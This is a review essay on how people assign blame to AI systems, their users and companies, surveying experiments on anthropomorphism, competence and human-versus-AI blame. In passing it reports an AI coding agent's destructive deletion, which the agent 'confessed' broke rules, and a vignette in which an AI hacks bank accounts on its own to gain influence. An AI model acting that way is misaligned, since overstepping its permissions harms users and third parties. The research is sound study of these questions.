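No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured blame while varying an AI's competence and holding its autonomy fixed. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* did the reverse, varying how much an AI decided for itself while keeping its effectiveness and range of abilities the same.

Among older studies, the taxi experiment by Stojilović and colleagues comes closest, because it varied driving skill separately from foresight and effort. Participants rated the self-driving car and the human driver as about equally autonomous (65.1 and 64.5 out of 100), so perceived autonomy can't explain why they initially blamed the car more. But Stojilović and colleagues didn't compare autonomy ratings between skilled and unskilled drivers, so skill could still have affected perceived autonomy.

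The South Korean trial of self-driving cars with different abilities may help once its results appear.

A controlled experiment could compare two coding agents with the same permissions, instructions and written warning about a risky command. One would complete 95% of routine jobs without an error, and the other 70%. After both make the same destructive mistake, participants would rate how much blame each agent deserves, how competent it is, how freely it acted and whether it knew the risk. If people blame the better agent more even though they think both knew the risk and acted equally freely, competence would have its own effect on blame. If the difference in blame appears only among people who think the better agent knew more, competence probably increases blame by making the agent seem more reckless.

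## Human-likeness and perceived minds

Giving the fertiliser robot something like emotions did not change how much people blamed it. But companies usually make AI systems seem human in more obvious ways, with names, faces, voices and friendly personalities. People respond by anthropomorphising these systems, or attributing human traits to them, including a mind. This could affect blame because people expect more of a machine that seems human, because they see it as somebody they can blame, or because they like it and forgive it. There is some evidence for each explanation, but human traits increase blame in some experiments and reduce it in others.

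### An AI with a life story

In 2020, Stanford Medical Center gave early COVID-19 vaccines to some administrators and remote workers but to only 7 of its more than 1,300 resident physicians. Its leaders apologised and attributed the mistake to "very complex algorithms". Some protesters chanted "Algorithm sucks". Joo (2024) begins *It's the AI's fault, not mine* with this case and asks whether organisations can shift blame onto software more easily when the software seems to have a mind.

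In Joo's first study, 180 people each read three stories based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. They rated the AI's mind from 1 to 7, on questions such as whether it could plan its actions or feel emotions, and divided 100 points of responsibility among four parties. On average, they gave 40.5 points to the programmer, 34.8 to the company, 16.9 to the government and 7.8 to the AI. Each extra point on the mind scale went with 3.8 more responsibility points for the AI and 3 fewer for the company. This link is clearer than the one Nguyen and colleagues found among mock jurors, perhaps because Joo's participants rated the AI in the story, while the jurors rated the AI they use in daily life. But the correlation does not show whether the perceived mind or the blame came first.

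Joo then ran two experiments that varied how human the AI seemed. In one, 163 people read about an AI that had unfairly distributed vaccines or censored important news. For some, the AI was an unnamed program. For others, it was Tay, described as a tall 30-year-old man who enjoys reading and hiking, likes coffee and has a dog. Participants rated each party's fault separately, from 1 to 7. In the other experiment, 101 people read about an AI that had shown violent videos to a three-year-old, and divided 100 points of blame among five parties. The human-like version of this AI was Tony, a "fun-loving guy" who plays the guitar and can make intentional decisions.

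| Party | Fault from 1 to 7, unnamed AI | Fault from 1 to 7, Tay | Share of 100 points, unnamed AI | Share of 100 points, Tony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.36 | 3.03 | 5.8 | 10.2 |
| Programmer | 5.78 | 6.13 | 22.5 | 25.4 |
| Company | 5.63 | 6.04 | 29.5 | 23.2 |
| Company's AI management team | – | – | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Government | 5.02 | 5.23 | 11.2 | 11.1 |

Human traits raised blame for the AI in both experiments (*d* of about 0.35 to 0.4), though participants still blamed every human party more. The traits reduced blame for the company only when participants had to divide 100 points among the parties. When participants rated each party separately, they rated the company's fault slightly higher with the human-like AI, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). Joo concedes that the scapegoating result depends on how the question is asked.

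The rating format may not be the whole explanation. Converting the separate ratings into shares, as in the invented example in the first section, gives the company about 30% of the blame whether or not the AI is Tay. In the experiment with Tony, the company lost 6.3 points but the AI gained only 4.4, and most of the rest went to the programmer, so people don't seem to have simply moved blame from the company to its AI. Joo also used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. Ordinary two-sided tests would give *p* values between 0.08 and 0.09 for both the AI's gain and the company's loss. The evidence that a human-like AI reduces the blame on its maker is therefore weak, even in the study people are most likely to cite for it.

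The evidence that human traits increase blame for the AI itself is better, though each of the two experiments has a different problem. Tony's description mentioned intentional decisions as well as a hobby, which may have made Tony seem more autonomous. Tay shares its name with a Microsoft chatbot notorious for racist posts in 2016, and some participants may have remembered that chatbot.

Joo's results fit the idea that people are more likely to blame an AI when they perceive it as having a mind. Participants liked and trusted Tay no more than the unnamed program, so warmth toward Tay and higher expectations of it are less likely to explain the results.

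### When someone else may be at fault

In Joo's stories, the AI had clearly done something wrong. *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014) found that human traits had the opposite effect when another driver caused an accident. One hundred people used a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car, another used a car that could control its own steering and speed, and a third used the same self-driving car with a woman's name, Iris, and a recorded human voice. The voice followed the script that an experimenter read to the second group, so both groups heard nearly the same information.

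During the drive, another car pulled out and hit the participant's car. The crash was almost unavoidable, and the other driver was clearly at fault. Participants rated how responsible their car, its designers and its manufacturer were, and how much each deserved punishment. On a combined scale with an average of about 0, blame was 0.47 for the unnamed self-driving car and 0.11 for the one named Iris (*d* = 0.44). The ordinary car scored −0.60.

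Waytz and colleagues had predicted this result. Participants rated Iris better than the unnamed car at thinking, planning and sensing its surroundings (7.3 against 5.9 out of 10). Those with Iris also stayed calmer in the crash, according to their heart rates and observers who watched the videos. If somebody hits a driver you consider competent, you have more reason to think the accident was the other person's fault. Waytz and colleagues cite research from the 1970s and 1980s in which observers choosing between two people tended to blame the less competent one for a failure.

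The experiment is limited evidence about blame for AI because its blame score combines the car, its designers and its manufacturer. It can't show whether participants excused Iris, the company or both. Waytz and colleagues also couldn't test what happens when the car causes the crash, a limitation they point out.

In *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (2023), Kawai and colleagues studied a failure that could have been either side's fault. They had 48 young adults in Japan play a game against a woman, a small talking robot and a computer, with ten rounds against each. In each round, the player and the partner each chose to demand more money or give it to the other. A player who demanded while the partner gave earned 100 yen. If both demanded, both lost 10 yen.

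The researchers rigged the game by falsely telling players that earlier participants had earned 500 yen on average, and by having every partner demand six times and give four times in random order. A player who demanded in every round would have earned only 340 yen. Afterwards, players rated how far they and their partner had each caused the disappointing result, and how responsible each was for it. They also rated the partner's mind on agency and experience.

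Players who thought the robot had more agency were less likely to see it, rather than themselves, as the cause (a correlation of −0.40) or as responsible (−0.43). Those who thought it had more capacity for feeling held it more responsible (0.34). For the computer, none of these correlations was significant.

Kawai and colleagues suggest that players who considered the robot clever concluded that they had played badly themselves, and that attributing feelings to the robot made its selfish choices look deliberate. The findings are correlations among 48 people. The correlations for the computer ran in the same directions but were weaker, so the apparent difference between robot and computer could be due to chance. Kawai and colleagues also note that Japanese people tend to attribute failures to themselves, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

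Still, both experiments suggest that competence can be a clue to who caused a failure. If observers are unsure whether a capable machine or a fallible person is at fault, they have reason to suspect the person. In the darts study, by contrast, everyone on a losing team had visibly missed, so skill could only make the miss look worse. The uncertainty about who caused the failure also explains an apparent conflict with earlier research by Gray and colleagues, which Kawai and colleagues discuss. Gray's participants were asked which of two characters deserved more punishment if both had caused a death, so they did not have to work out who caused it, and they tended to choose the character with more agency.

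### Angry customers and high expectations

Giving an AI human traits can also make its failures more disappointing. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies of customer service chatbots. The first used 461,689 chats between customers of a mobile phone company and its chatbot, which appeared as a cartoon woman with a name and a profile page. Among customers who used angry words, the more often they addressed the chatbot by name, the lower their satisfaction ratings were. Among other customers, using the name made no difference.

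Customers who use a chatbot's name may differ from others in many ways, so the other four studies were experiments. In one, 197 people imagined that a camera they had bought for a trip had arrived broken. Half read extra details designed to make them angry, such as being passed from one representative to another. All of them then chatted with either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", who had a face and spoke in the first person. The chat ended without clearly solving the problem.

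Angry participants gave Jamie 2.09 stars out of 5 and the automated centre 2.58. Participants in the calmer version rated Jamie slightly higher, but the difference could be due to chance. In a similar experiment with sad customers, Jamie got 2.53 stars and the automated centre 1.90.

Crolic and colleagues argue that giving a chatbot human traits raises people's expectations, which the chatbot then fails to meet. In an experiment with 171 people, those about to use a chatbot called Jamie expected more help than those about to use the automated centre (5.50 against 4.94 on a seven-point scale). Afterwards, the two groups rated the help they had received about equally (3.88 and 4.09). Among angry participants, those who had dealt with Jamie were less willing to buy the camera.

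In a statistical test, expectations accounted for only a small part of this drop in willingness to buy, but another experiment gave better evidence of their role by changing them directly. Some of its 302 angry participants read a warning not to get their hopes too high because the assistant was just a bot. Participants who saw no warning rated the company 3.90 out of 7 after chatting with Jamie and 4.63 after using the automated centre. Among those who were warned, the ratings were 4.32 and 4.25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human traits did no harm when the chatbot solved the problem.

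High expectations alone did not cause the effect. In the experiment that measured them, calm participants were as disappointed in Jamie as angry ones, but they did not punish the company for it. Crolic and colleagues suggest that anger makes people look for someone to hold responsible, which resembles Alicke's idea of blame validation.

The five studies in *Blame the Bot* measured satisfaction, opinions of the company and willingness to buy, but not how much blame people thought the chatbot deserved. The results still pose a problem for the scapegoat theory that a company can shift blame onto a friendly assistant, because the assistant made angry customers think less of the company.

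A more recent study casts doubt on how far this result applies to modern chatbots. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that users did not think a more human-like version of a chatbot was more competent. The most human-like version had a name, used emojis, varied its response speed and showed empathy. Users rated it 0.39 points more human than the most machine-like version on a five-point scale, but it did not increase trust everywhere, whether the researchers asked about trust or measured it in a game with real money.

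Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' result seems to contradict Crolic and colleagues', but the two studies asked about competence at different times. Crolic and colleagues found higher expectations before the chat and no difference afterwards, while Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked only afterwards. A name and a face may matter mainly to people who haven't yet seen what a system can do. If so, they will affect blame more among people who read about an AI's failure in the news than among people who use it.

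### Feelings and forgiveness

Human traits can also soften people's reactions when a machine fails. *Robots at Work* (2021), by Yam, Bigman and colleagues, includes a field study at the world's first hotel staffed by robots. Customers were generally more satisfied with robots that seemed more human, and Yam and colleagues traced this to the robots' perceived capacity for feeling, not to their perceived ability to think and plan. Service failures also reduced satisfaction less when customers thought the robots had feelings. A laboratory experiment with a service robot produced the same results.

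This looks like the reverse of what Kawai and colleagues found, since players who attributed feelings to the robot held it more responsible. In Joo's first study, too, perceived feelings predicted responsibility more strongly than perceived thinking and planning did. One possible explanation is that people can forgive someone they still hold responsible, and they may find it easier to forgive a waiter who seems sorry than a vending machine. A hotel guest could think that a robot with feelings was at fault for bringing the wrong bag and still not mind much. To test this, researchers would have to measure both blame and satisfaction after the same failure, which none of these studies did.

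The machine's role may also matter. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Yam writes that people see robots as friends when the robots serve them, and as threats when the robots can criticise or replace them. The article lists a 2022 paper on workers who were more spiteful towards robot supervisors that seemed more human. A robot that competes with a player for money is closer to a threat than one that carries luggage.

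How a machine responds after it fails can also matter. Workplace Insight (2021) reports research in which humanoid robots received most of the criticism for service failures, but people were more likely to forgive them after a sincere apology. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) summarises an experiment by Kim and Song in which human-like agents regained more trust by blaming themselves, whereas machine-like agents did better by blaming circumstances. People may expect an apology from something that seems to have a mind and an explanation from something that doesn't. These findings concern trust and forgiveness, so they don't show that an apology lowers blame. An apology could raise blame by confirming that the machine was at fault.

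Stedtler and Leventi (2025) argue in *Who is responsible?* that human traits also bring stereotypes, so people may judge a robot's errors by what they expect of the social group it resembles. They cite an experiment in which male participants disliked female robots, but not male ones, for refusing morally questionable commands. In another, men preferred apologetic voice assistants with female voices to apologetic ones with male voices. These experiments measured preferences, not blame, and the paper presents no new experiment. Still, gender could have contributed to the difference between Joo's study and the one with Iris, because Joo's human-like AIs were both men and Iris was a woman. Crolic and colleagues avoided this problem by pretesting names and faces and choosing neutral ones.

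### Which explanation fits

The studies differ in who caused the bad outcome and in what people rated.

| Study | Who was at fault | What people rated | Effect of human-likeness or perceived mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joo | The AI | Blame for each party | More blame for the AI |
| Waytz and colleagues | Another driver | Blame for the car and its makers | Less blame |
| Kawai and colleagues | Unclear | Responsibility of the robot compared with the player | Less if the robot seemed able to think and plan, more if it seemed to have feelings |
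| Crolic and colleagues | The chatbot, which left a problem unsolved | Satisfaction and opinions of the company | Worse ratings from angry customers |
| Yam and colleagues | The service robot | Customer satisfaction | Failures did less damage if the robot seemed to have feelings |

Expected competence explains more of the table than either of the other accounts, provided that it can both reduce and increase blame. In the path model, observers decide who caused a harm before they ask whether that agent could have prevented it. If people think a human-like machine is more competent, they should be less likely to see it as the cause, as in the simulator and the Japanese game. Once they know the machine caused the failure, the same belief should make the failure harder to excuse. The customers studied by Crolic and colleagues fit this second prediction reasonably well, although the path model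 does not explain why only angry customers reacted.

Competence does not explain Joo's results so easily. An AI that censors the news or ranks important people ahead of doctors for a vaccine has arguably done something wrong rather than done its job badly, and describing Tay as having a hobby and a dog did not make people trust it more. It seems more plausible that perceiving a mind in the AI led people to see it as something they could blame. A proper target of blame must be able to understand norms, and this is easier to imagine of an AI described as a man who likes coffee than of one described as a ranking program.

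Warmth is needed to explain only the hotel guests' reactions and the effect of apologies. In both cases, people rated how they felt about the machine afterwards, not how much it was to blame. Warmth might also have contributed to the result for Iris, but participants did not like Iris significantly more than the unnamed self-driving car.

No single explanation fits every study, and this combination of explanations was put together after the results were known. Researchers could test it with two versions of a story in which a company's records are wrong after an employee and an AI assistant have both edited them. If nobody knows who made the mistake, giving the assistant a name and a voice should shift blame towards the employee. If the log shows that the assistant made it, the same name and voice should increase blame for the assistant.

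### Do these findings hold for modern chatbots?

Joo collected the data in January and February 2022, before most people had talked to a fluent chatbot. Nobody appears to have published a replication with current chatbots or AI agents. One is needed more now because a system can now seem human without a biography. In the first study by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes. Although they knew it was a chatbot and its instructions stopped it from posing as a human, 68% rated it as at least somewhat human-like, 90% as at least somewhat intelligent and 75% as at least somewhat conscious.

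When asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% of participants mentioned the flow of the conversation and 23% the speed of its replies. Fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness. People may therefore rate a chatbot as conscious without having thought much about its mind, which is a reason for caution about any study that uses such ratings to explain blame.

The closest recent test with a chatbot varied only the wording. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) had students read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous home cure for a cold put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error" and based its advice on what it "knew" about users. In the other, the company had created a tool, and the harmful recommendation "was generated" by it. The 122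 students included in the analysis rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients on scales up to 100.

The average ratings barely differed. The AI averaged 49.9 points when the story described it as acting and 49.1 when the story described it as a tool, while the company averaged 72.1 and 69.3. Because answers clustered at 0, 50 and 100, Petersen and Almor used a statistical model that doesn't depend on averages and accounts for participants' experience with AI. In that model, the active wording increased the responsibility assigned to the AI by people with little experience of AI (*p* = 0.032) but not by more experienced people.

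In the model, the active wording also reduced the company's responsibility, although the raw averages point slightly the other way. This reduction was stronger among experienced participants, who did not hold the AI more responsible. If readers were moving blame from the company to the AI, the same people should have blamed the company less and the AI more. The result therefore does not clearly support the worry in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent".

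Participants' experience with AI mattered more than wording. The quarter with the least experience gave the AI 59.6 points of responsibility on average, compared with 33.8 from the quarter with the most. This is a correlation among students, who mostly rated their own experience as very low. If using AI makes people less inclined to hold it responsible, a first-person "confession" like the one from PocketOS's coding agent should sway people who have never used such a tool more than engineers who use one every day.

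## When the same failure brings an AI more or less blame than a human

Other experiments compare an AI with a person who does the same thing. They often find a blame asymmetry, meaning that one receives more blame than the other for the same failure. In the driving studies by the Cardiff researchers and by Franklin and colleagues, the machine usually received more blame, but the direction varies across the wider literature.

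A 2025 review, *How AI Reshapes Human Morality*, reports that people tend to blame an AI more than a human for causing harm. But a meta-analysis, *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025), found that people held machines less responsible than humans. It pooled experiments in which people dealt with either a human partner or a computer agent, such as a robot or chatbot, that performed equally well. Across the 12 studies that measured responsibility, the average Hedges' *g*, a version of *d* adjusted for small samples, was −0.51 (95% confidence interval −0.72 to −0.30).

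Results varied a lot, and Zhou and colleagues estimate that 82% of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. If the studies were about equally precise, the published figures imply that the true effect in a new study would probably lie between about −1.2 and 0.2. In most new experiments, people should therefore assign less responsibility to the machine than to a human, but in a few they could assign slightly more.

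The meta-analysis also differs from most blame experiments in that its participants dealt with the machine themselves or imagined doing so, whereas someone reading about a self-driving car crash is judging harm to a stranger. Its responsibility ratings included credit for successes as well as blame for failures, so a reluctance to praise machines would also lower the average. The gap was −0.63 in the nine studies with imagined interactions and −0.19 in the three with live ones, though the −0.19 could be due to chance. It is unclear whether live contact made the difference, because all the imagined interactions took place online and all the live ones in laboratories.

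People also rated the machines as less competent than the humans (*g* = −0.46 in 23 studies), although both performed equally well. The path model predicts less blame for an agent that seems less competent, so low perceived competence could explain part of the gap in responsibility, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this link.

### Accidents usually count against the machine

Road accidents are the clearest case in which people blame an AI more than a human. In a 2020 experiment, Hong, Wang and Lanz had 284 people read about an accident involving either an AI driver or a human one, and participants blamed the AI more. Hong and colleagues suggest that people are more willing to blame a driver they see as unlike themselves.

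Peng Liu and a colleague, Du, studied crashes of semi-automated cars, in which a human and an automated system share the driving. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021), participants assigned more blame when the system caused the crash than when the human did. They also considered the crash more severe and less acceptable, and thought the victim should receive more compensation. These results held whether the victim was injured or killed. Liu and Du proposed that crashes caused by machines provoke stronger negative feelings, which increase blame.

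A later experiment casts doubt on that explanation. In *Road Rage Against the Machine*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from 325 of Liu and Du's Chinese participants and then gave a different story to 259 new participants. When a car suddenly changes lanes, a vehicle working for a supermarket chain swerves to avoid it, loses control and kills a pedestrian. Participants in both experiments answered the same questions on scales from 1 to 10.

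| Experiment and rating | Human driver | Machine driver | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Du: blame | 7.42 | 7.92 | 0.27 |
| Liu and Du: causal responsibility | 7.22 | 7.90 | 0.36 |
| Liu and Du: negative feelings | 7.04 | 7.81 | 0.42 |
| Chu and colleagues: blame | 5.24 | 6.73 | 0.59 |
| Chu and colleagues: causal responsibility | 6.08 | 6.82 | 0.30 |
| Chu and colleagues: negative feelings | 7.43 | 7.38 | −0.02 |

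In the new story, the machine's crash upset people no more than the human's did, yet the gap in blame was larger. Chu and colleagues conclude that something other than emotion caused the gap, but they don't know what.

In both experiments, participants who read about a human rated "the driver", while those who read about a machine rated the automated system and its manufacturer together. People often blame the company behind a self-driving car heavily, as they did in the taxi experiment by Stojilović and colleagues. Some of the extra blame in the table may therefore be directed at the manufacturer, and neither experiment shows how much people blamed the machine itself.

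Chu and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the supermarket story in 2023. It rated blame at 6.72 for the machine and 3.80 for the human, a gap about twice as large as the one among people. The effect size (*d* = 3.05) makes the difference look even larger because GPT-4 gave nearly the same answers each time. People who ask a chatbot who was to blame for a crash could get an answer that blames the machine more than they would, though newer models may answer differently.

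People can also blame machines more than humans when an outside event causes the accident. Chu and colleagues describe experiments by Hidalgo and colleagues (2021) in which a falling tree or a pedestrian running into the road led to a crash. The American participants judged a driverless car's action as more harmful than the same action by a human, and held the car more responsible. In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, Hidalgo says people were especially unforgiving of machines when an accident caused physical harm.

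The pattern extends beyond driving, but it has exceptions. In *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents*, people blamed AI advisers more than human ones. Those who felt positively about AI blamed advisers less, whereas the Cardiff studies found no link between earlier attitudes and blame. Stojilović and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Li and colleagues in which people blamed self-driving cars less than human drivers for accidents such as injuries to pedestrians. Gómez-Sánchez and colleagues found that people blamed humans more than AI for aeroplane crashes.

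### Wrongs that depend on motive usually count against the human

People tend to judge a human more harshly than an AI when the harm is a moral wrong rather than an accident. Bigman and colleagues (2022), cited in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), found that people feel less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a human does. This doesn't establish that people also blame algorithms less, since outrage is an emotion and blame is a judgment, but the two probably share a cause here. Someone who rejects a job applicant because she is a woman is likely to be prejudiced, whereas software may do the same because of patterns in its data.

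In the first study in *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence* (Wilson, Stefanik and Shank, 2022), participants judged humans to be more wrong, more intentional and more blameworthy than AIs across a range of scenarios. When participants explained their answers, they often described the AI as programmed and therefore not intending the result. They saw humans as acting intentionally, and either held them fully responsible or excused them for making a mistake.

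A second study produced the same results and also tested whether comparing the AI with the human affects judgment. Some participants saw the AI's version of a scenario while rating the human's, or the reverse. This made no significant difference, so people apparently judge the two differently whether or not they see them side by side.

In the taxi experiment, learning that the crash was intentional raised blame by 11.9 points for the human driver but by only 5.8 for the self-driving car. Human drivers also received four of the five highest average ratings among the experiment's 64 versions, and four of the five lowest. With only about 40 readers per version, the extremes partly reflect chance, but the pattern suggests that knowing what a driver wanted and tried to do changes blame more when the driver is human.

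Hidalgo and colleagues' results complicate this account, because their participants thought the unlucky driverless car had acted more intentionally than the human. Perhaps people see a human's swerve as a reflex, but think a car swerves because its program chose to. But participants in Wilson and colleagues' study excused the AI because it followed a program. People can take "it was programmed to do that" to mean either that the machine didn't choose the harm or that the harm was no accident.

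### Experiments that found little or no difference

Three papers report no general difference in blame between humans and machines. The results are less alike than that suggests.

The first fertiliser experiment, which compared a human, a company and a robot, is better evidence of slightly less blame for the robot than of equal blame, although Stuart and Kneer conclude that people did not generally blame AI agents more or less than the others. Participants blamed the robot less than the human in three of the four versions of the story. They blamed the company about as much as the human, and thought using the fertiliser was about equally wrong whoever did it. Stuart and Kneer call the overall effect of agent type on blame small (partial eta squared of 0.038). But if the human and the company count as one group, it corresponds to a *d* of about 0.4, as large as the extra blame for self-driving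 cars in the Cardiff studies.

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, report three studies with 628 people in all. In their stories, set in driving, medicine and the military, a human and a machine act independently, and either can break a norm. Participants blamed whoever broke the norm, and this effect was the same for both. In the third study, the more participants blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other. Readers could compare the two agents' conduct directly, which they can't do when a story includes only a machine. This comparison may have drawn their attention to what each agent did rather than to whether it was a human or a machine.

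In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents* (2025), Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado told 298 people about a patient who contacts a mental health service and harms herself a few hours later. She talks to either a human helpline therapist or an AI assistant. Depending on the version, the therapist calms her and guides her through breathing exercises, follows a script that doesn't respond to what she says, or is uncaring. Qiao and colleagues expected participants to blame the AI more, but the AI and human therapists received similar blame in each version.

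When the therapist followed a script or was uncaring, participants thought Ben was better able than BeBetter to foresee the outcome. Under the path model, this should have lowered the blame for BeBetter, so something else must have offset it. People may have thought that an AI unable to recognise a crisis should not have been talking to the patient. This might also explain why average blame for the therapist, the service's founder and the clinician who recommended it was higher in the AI version.

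The experiment could also have missed a real gap. Its six groups had about 50 people each, so it could reliably detect only differences well above half a standard deviation, and most of the differences in the driving studies were smaller than that.

### Does a worse outcome increase the blame on a machine?

In road accidents, worse outcomes seem to increase blame for machines as they do for humans. Hong and colleagues and the Cardiff researchers both found that drivers received more blame when the outcome was more severe.

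The fertiliser robot may be an exception. The evidence that participants blamed it less when people fell ill is weak, but there is better evidence that the outcome affected blame for the robot differently from blame for the human and the company (partial eta squared of 0.040, *p* < 0.001). Harm raised blame for the human and the company when they had not known about the pollution, as earlier research on human agents would predict.

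Stuart and Kneer suggest that people look for a responsible human once someone is hurt. They also offer an explanation that treats blame as a way of teaching. On this account, if nobody is hurt, people blame the robot so that it will be more careful. Once somebody is hurt, they blame the human they see as the real cause, because they want to change that person's behaviour.

Either explanation could reconcile the fertiliser story with the road accidents. The fertiliser story names a farming company that uses the robot, so readers have an obvious human organisation to blame. A passenger car has a manufacturer too, but a short vignette may not mention it. If this is right, people should blame the machine less for more severe harm only when the story offers someone else to hold responsible. But the evidence is thin, because the outcome made no clear difference in the researchers' later experiment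 with the same company.

Blame may also depend on whether people have dealt with the AI directly. EASP's *Social Psychology in the Age of AI* (2026), the programme of a European social psychology meeting, includes three experiments by de Mello and Inzlicht on why people punish AI. When participants reasoned abstractly about an AI's wrongdoing, their first impulse was to penalise its creators. But when an AI wronged them in a game, they took tokens away from it as retribution, even though they knew it would not be aware of the punishment. People who read about a failure may therefore be more likely to look for a responsible human than people who suffer it.

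Stuart and Kneer point out that if people do blame machines less for worse outcomes, robots trained with human blame as feedback could learn to prefer situations in which they are more likely to harm someone.

### Sacrificing one person to save several

With moral dilemmas, researchers can vary the choice as well as the agent. In the trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save them is to push a person off a bridge. Both choices are intentional, so in the path model blame depends on the agent's reasons, not on its ability to prevent the harm.

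In studies that began in 2015, Malle and colleagues found that people blamed robots more than humans for failing to sacrifice one person to save several. According to Stuart and Kneer, Malle and colleagues suggest that people may not grant robots the same moral justifications for harmful decisions. Most readers can sympathise with a person who can't bring themselves to kill, even if more people die as a result, but they may see no such excuse for a robot and expect it to save the larger number.

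The first experiment in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* (2023) found a different pattern. In it, 195 people judged a human or an AI that either acted or did nothing in a trolley dilemma. They rated the AI's choice as less moral (53.1 against 61.7, *d* of about 0.3), and the gap was the same whether the agent acted or not. They also blamed the AI more, but did not consider its choice more wrong or less permissible. If people expected machines in particular to save the larger number, they should have judged the AI more harshly for doing nothing than for acting.

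The difference between human and AI agents disappeared in the footbridge dilemma. According to PsyPost's *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents*, participants thought pushing the person off the bridge deserved more blame than doing nothing, whether a human or an AI did it. People may object so strongly to pushing someone to their death that it hardly matters who does it.

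In both lines of work, people can blame a machine more than a human for a deliberate choice, so intention alone does not always make them harsher on the human. Humans are usually at a disadvantage because people can suspect them of malice or prejudice, as in discrimination cases. That disadvantage disappears in dilemmas where both the human and the machine are trying to save lives, because nobody suspects either of a bad motive.

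### What decides the direction

Blame depends partly on how competent people think the AI or human is at the particular task. In the bus scene, people blamed the human more, apparently because they expected a human to anticipate the danger. Schulman, Bigman and Ferguson summarise six studies with about 2,700 people in the EASP programme, and these suggest a related reason. People expect an AI's performance to vary less than a human's, so the same improvement or decline changes their impression of the AI more. When the researchers gave people equal information about how much each one's performance varied, the difference disappeared.

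These studies measured impressions, not blame, but they suggest that people may excuse a human's failure, but not an AI's, as a bad day. People might say this of a good driver who crashes, but if they think software performs the same way every time, they are more likely to see its crash as a defect. The bad-day excuse should matter most in accidents, where Wilson and colleagues' participants also sometimes excused humans for making a mistake.

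But beliefs about ability don't explain every result. People thought the AI therapist and the self-driving cars in the study by Franklin and colleagues were at a disadvantage, yet made no allowance for it. They may also think a machine shouldn't do a job it can't do well.

How a story describes the fault can also change the result. A story that attributes a human's crash to inattention and a machine's to a malfunction describes two different failures, because the driver could have avoided the lapse, while a malfunction suggests that whoever designed or maintained the system is at fault. Readers who want to blame the manufacturer may do so by blaming the machine, especially if the question combines the two, as in Liu and Du's experiment. The wording of the question also affects the result. Zhou and colleagues pooled ratings of responsibility, which can include credit, while most of the accident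 studies asked about blame for a harm.

Perceived intent matters most when a bad motive would make the act worse. When a human manager discriminates out of prejudice, people can condemn that motive, but they may struggle to see any motive in an algorithm. In an accident, the human has no bad motive to condemn, and the taxi experiment suggests that good intentions may even help the human more than the machine.

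People can also apply different norms to humans and machines, such as expecting a robot, more than a human, to save the larger number of people. When both face the same clear rule and the story shows who broke it, as in the studies by Meier and colleagues, people assign blame based on the violation, and whether the agent is a human or a machine matters little.

The same event can fit several of these patterns. Someone who thinks of the PocketOS deletion as an accident might blame the coding agent more than an employee who made the same mistake, because people expect software to perform consistently. Someone who reads the agent's "confession" and concludes that it knowingly broke the rules would probably judge an employee more harshly for doing the same, since an employee could have acted out of spite or contempt for the company.

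## How blame is divided among the AI, its user and the companies behind it

After a real failure, observers usually have to divide blame among an AI, its user and one or more companies that contributed in different ways, as in the PocketOS deletion, rather than compare the AI with a human who did the same job. Beliefs about the AI's competence affect this division partly by changing how people use the AI. People give a system they consider capable more freedom and check its work less, and both decisions affect how observers judge the humans involved.

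### Who chose the method

In the bank-hacking story, a user called Henry Brown asks an AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI breaks into hundreds of accounts to do it. Nguyen and colleagues note that real AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other organisations' systems in 2026.

In the second study of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, about 160 people each read one of three versions of a story about an AI and its user, Brown. In the low-autonomy version, Brown tells the AI to get money by infiltrating a particular bank. In the medium version, he asks only for money and the AI picks the method. In the high version, he mentions that he wants to fund a political campaign but asks for nothing, and the AI decides on its own to hack the bank because money would increase its influence. Participants rated each party's blame separately,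 from 0 to 100.

| AI's autonomy | Who set the goal | Who chose to hack | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | User | User | 47 | 87 |
| Medium | User | AI | 74 | 50 |
| High | AI | AI | 73 | 49 |

The AI robbed the same bank in every version, but when it chose the method, its blame rose by 26 points and the user's fell by 37. Observers apparently care who chose the harmful method. Giving the AI a goal of its own as well made no detectable further difference, and the groups were large enough to rule out all but a fairly small effect.

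Blame for the user also stopped falling. Brown received 49 points in the high-autonomy version, where he only talked about his plans. Some participants may have picked the middle of the scale because they were unsure, and others may have felt that anyone who uses such a powerful system accepts some of the risk.

Participants also thought the AI could foresee more when it had more autonomy. They rated its foresight at 52 points when it followed Brown's order and 69 when it chose the method, though nothing in the story made it more intelligent. An AI that acts on its own initiative may seem more competent, at least at foreseeing problems, and under the path model this should also increase the blame it receives.

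### The same act by a human

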